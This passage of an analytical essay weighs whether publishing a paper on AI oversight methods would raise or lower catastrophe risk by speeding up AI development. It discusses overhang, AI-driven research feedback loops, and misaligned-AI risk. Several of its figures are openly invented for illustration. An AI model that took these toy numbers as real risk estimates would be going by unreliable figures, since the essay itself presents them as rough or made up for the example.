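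*Cruxes for overhang* describes two simple models of what happens when a leading developer pauses training larger models. In one, the developer catches up with an underlying trend as soon as it resumes. In the other, progress resumes at the old rate, so a one-year pause leaves the developer a year behind permanently. The post suggests that the truth is probably somewhere in between, and that feedback from revenue, talent and experience makes full catch-up less realistic.

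For the oversight paper, assuming full catch-up amounts to using the lead-time rule again. If the team withholds the method, developers fall behind until somebody rediscovers it, then catch up at once to where they would have been. If progress instead only resumes at the old rate after the rediscovery, some of the delay lasts.

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searched several hundred graphs of technological progress, from a database with 135 entries and a set of 21 case studies, for an outside interruption followed by rapid growth back to the old trend. The closest match was the land speed record. The war stopped progress in 1939, while engineers went on developing jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds rose very fast for two years without quite returning to the earlier trend. Optical cables fit the rest of the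 pattern better, but their pause came from technical difficulties rather than an outside interruption.

This is decent evidence against expecting full catch-up after a ban on a whole technology. Bans are rarely lifted all at once, as the post points out, and investors and researchers leave in the meantime. It is much weaker evidence against catch-up when a single method is withheld, because the rest of the field keeps working and a developer who later learns the method can use it in the next training run. For example, developers could switch to Chinchilla scaling without repeating the years they had spent on the old rule.

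People also disagree about how bad a rebound would be. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* argues that for a pause to backfire, the rebound would have to be so fast that safety researchers had made less progress by the time AI reached a given level of capabilities than they would have without the pause. According to the post, this is far from obvious, because a side effect of slowing down would have to outweigh the direct effect. A commenter on the post answered that after a three-year pause a billion dollars might buy 64 times as much computation. That figure assumes a fourfold improvement in each of three generations of chips, based on one comparison between two graphics cards. It also assumes that chipmakers would improve their products just as quickly after losing some of their best customers.

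### AI systems that speed up AI research

So far R has been a constant. It may not stay constant if AI systems do more of the research, because a more capable model then helps to build the next one. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would keep accelerating with no growth in staff or chips. In the simplest version of their model, it does so if

(return to research) × (response of research to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

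Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. They use 1 for the return to research, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown roughly threefold a year. They use 6.5 for the response of capability to efficiency, meaning that multiplying efficiency by *e* (about 2.7) adds 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive, since 1 / 6.5 is about 0.15.

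Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI benefited engineers. In a later survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9% per point, since the sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09. Multiplying the three terms gives a loop strength of about 0.56, well short of 1.

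Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop weaker still. But an average over 16 points is weak evidence about the latest ones. If the first eight points made staff only 1.3 times as productive and the next eight accounted for the rest, each recent point raised productivity by about 15%, which is roughly the threshold. In METR (2026), a note on the paper, two of its authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

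Loop strength also determines how long a head start lasts. Cunningham and colleagues don't calculate this, but it follows from their equations if we also assume that efficiency triples every year and that doubling research effort doubles the rate of improvement. If P is the loop strength, the share of a small head start that remains after *t* years is roughly 3^(−(1 − P) × t).

| Loop strength | Left after 1 year | Left after 5 years |
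|---|---|---|
| 0 (AI does no research) | 33% | Under 1% |
| 0.56 (the rough estimate) | 62% | 9% |
| 1 (the threshold) | 100% | 100% |
| 1.2 | 125% | 300% |

Below the threshold, a field that gets ahead slows down until it is nearly back on its old path, because it has used up some of the easier discoveries. This happens even if nobody else would ever have found the method. At the threshold, the head start lasts indefinitely, as it would under plain exponential growth, and above the threshold it grows. For a milestone five years away, the 69-day head start shrinks to about 6 days at a strength of 0.56 and grows to about 200 days at 1.2.

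Feedback can also make a short lead matter more. By the same figures, a gain of 1.5 is worth 2.6 points on the index, which would raise research productivity by about a quarter while the lead lasted. Developers might use that time to make other discoveries, which they would keep after rivals caught up on the method.

Views differ widely on how strong the loop is likely to be. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple simulation in which growth becomes unbounded within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that friction will probably prevent this, because adding more computation and more AI agents to a problem brings more loss and repetition.

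*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which improvements shared between organisations can make the whole field self-amplifying even when no single organisation is. In the minimal version of the model, a higher baseline of research productivity speeds up progress without changing whether it amplifies itself. One paper with a gain of 1.5 is therefore unlikely to make the field self-amplifying, but a general habit of sharing such papers might.

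The loop could also run without reaching the milestone. Cunningham and colleagues think AI may get much better at tasks that are easy to check, such as making code run faster, before it improves at broader work. They also describe an extreme case in which better algorithms bring no benefit until developers have enough computation to use them. If frontier training works this way, a new algorithmic improvement might have no effect until the next data centre is running.

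### Dates that training doesn't set

Something other than training often delays a milestone. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A company may also hold back a finished model because of the results of its safety tests.

Suppose the milestone is the public release of a certain kind of system, and the saving lets a developer finish training 69 days sooner. If the release must follow an outside audit that starts whenever training ends, the release also comes 69 days sooner, but if the audit can start only on a fixed date, the release date doesn't change.

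The other half of the oversight paper, the method for catching serious errors, could matter more. A company that is waiting for its model to make fewer of these errors might release it months earlier once it can catch them. The formula leaves out this effect, and a compute-equivalent gain doesn't measure it. To estimate it, the team would have to know what developers are waiting for before they release a model, which can change after a single bad test.

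### What a week is worth

The usual case for delay is that it gives people time to make AI safer. Cunningham and colleagues say an acceleration would probably increase the risk from misaligned AI, because sudden jumps in capability leave less time for technical and social safeguards. To illustrate the scale with invented numbers, suppose the chance of a catastrophe from advanced AI is 10%, and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. One more week of work would then lower the risk by about 0.02 percentage points.

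That assumes every week of safety work is equally useful. *Cruxes for overhang* argues that time is worth more near the end, when researchers have more powerful models to study. In that case, the quantity to estimate is the time between the first models that allow the most useful safety work and the first dangerous models. If the paper being assessed brings both forward by ten days, this gap is unchanged. If it brings only the first forward, because the lead it gives disappears before the second arrives, researchers get more of the most useful time. If the first milestone has already passed, any acceleration shortens the gap.

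Delay also achieves little if a developer releases a system once the risk seems low enough. In that case, more safety work leads to an earlier release at the same level of risk. That level may be too high for everyone else, because the developer bears only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe.

A delay could even raise the risk. *Cruxes for overhang* notes that a limit on the size of training runs might make careful developers lose their lead. A commenter on Conjecture's post mentioned that people also argue for reaching advanced AI sooner because world politics might get worse and because advanced AI might help prevent other disasters. For this last benefit to cancel the 0.02 points a week in the example, advanced AI would have to remove other risks of about 1% a year. That is high, but some people think engineered pandemics and nuclear war pose a risk of roughly that size.

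In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord asks whether bringing progress forward has any value in itself. He imagines a burst of progress that puts everything, from science to moral norms, permanently a year ahead, and points out that its value depends on what eventually ends humanity's future.

If the end comes on a fixed date, for instance when the sun burns out, people skip a year at today's quality of life and gain one at the final quality, which may be much higher. If progress itself brings on the end, for instance through a technology that sooner or later destroys whoever invents it, then the end also comes a year earlier. People skip a year at today's quality and get nothing in return. For an advance of *s* years, the two results are approximately

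fixed end: s × (final quality − current quality)

end moves too: −s × (current quality)

If life at the end is ten times as good as now, advancing progress has positive expected value as long as the chance of a fixed end is above 10%. Ord doesn't say which kind of end is more likely. He argues that the historical record of progress improving people's lives can't settle the matter, because it doesn't show whether progress will also bring the end closer.

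The oversight paper speeds up AI rather than progress as a whole, so it could change how long the future lasts as well as how soon good things arrive. Even small changes in how long the future lasts tend to outweigh changes in timing. If the future would otherwise last only 1,000 years, a change of 0.02 percentage points in the chance of losing it is worth about ten weeks of that future, while good things arriving sooner is worth one week. Whether or not Ord's result holds for progress in general, the value of shifting AI's date depends mostly on how the shift affects risk.

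### A range for the oversight paper

We can now put the total into the earlier formula, A × (S − D × *v*), where A is adoption, S is the safety benefit, D is the date shift in weeks and *v* is the harm per week. One unit is 0.01 percentage points of the probability of catastrophe, so *v* is 2 in the example above. The figures for S are invented.

When every quantity in the table is at its middle setting, D is 10% of 69 days, or about one week, and the total is 0.5 × (3 − 0.98 × 2), or about +0.5. The last two columns show the total when one quantity moves to its low or high setting and the rest stay at their middle settings.

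| Quantity | Low | Middle | High | Total at low | Total at high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption (A) | 10% | 50% | 100% | +0.1 | +1.0 |
| Shift from the formula | 38 days | 69 days | 105 days | +1.0 | 0.0 |
| Share of the shift that remains | 0% | 10% | 100% | +1.5 | −8.3 |
| Harm per week (v) | −0.5 | 2 | 6 | +1.7 | −1.4 |
| Safety benefit (S) | 1 | 3 | 6 | −0.5 | +2.0 |

A negative harm per week means that an earlier milestone is slightly safer. The high setting of 6 assumes that the last weeks before a dangerous milestone are worth three times as much as the average week. Across all combinations of settings, the total ranges from −89 to +13.5, so the paper could raise the chance of catastrophe by up to 0.89 percentage points or lower it by up to about 0.14. Those extremes require several unlikely settings at once, but the models allow worse results. With a loop strength of 1.2, the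 share that remains after five years would be 300%.

As before, adoption never changes the sign of the total. Computing growth and the size of the saving matter less than the attention they get would suggest. The share of the shift that remains has the largest effect, and the total turns negative once that share exceeds about 15%.

Estimating these quantities separately is also risky, because some of them are probably correlated. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI research soon becomes self-sustaining, in which case all of the shift remains and each week of it does 6 units of harm. Otherwise none of the shift remains, and each week would do about 1.6 units. The averages are still 10% and 2, as in the middle column, but the expected harm at full adoption is 0.1 × 9.8 × 6, or 5.9 units, instead of 2. That exceeds the safety benefit of 3, so the net effect becomes negative even though the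 averages are the same. An analyst who multiplies the best guesses for each link would miss this.

Evidence could narrow the share that remains. Dated records of unpublished results would show how soon rivals tend to find the same thing. Developers could also test how much faster their researchers work with each new model, and Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies for data that would help with this, on their spending and on how much models contribute to research. The date of the milestone would still be a forecast. But if the milestone is at least several years away, rivals usually catch up within a year, and the loop stays well below the threshold, then a saving of 1.5 barely changes the date, and the case for publishing depends on the safety benefit.

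Evidence can also help estimate the harm per week. Researchers could compare what safety teams achieved with older and newer models, and check whether companies used extra time for safety at all. But it takes judgement to weigh misaligned AI against misuse, a careful developer's lead against a slower race, and other disasters against both. Someone who puts the harm at zero or below will think the paper is worth publishing however much of the shift remains, while someone who puts it at 6 will oppose publication if more than about 5% remains. DiGiovanni would say that nobody is entitled to settle on any one figure, and measuring computing growth or lead time would not resolve that objection.
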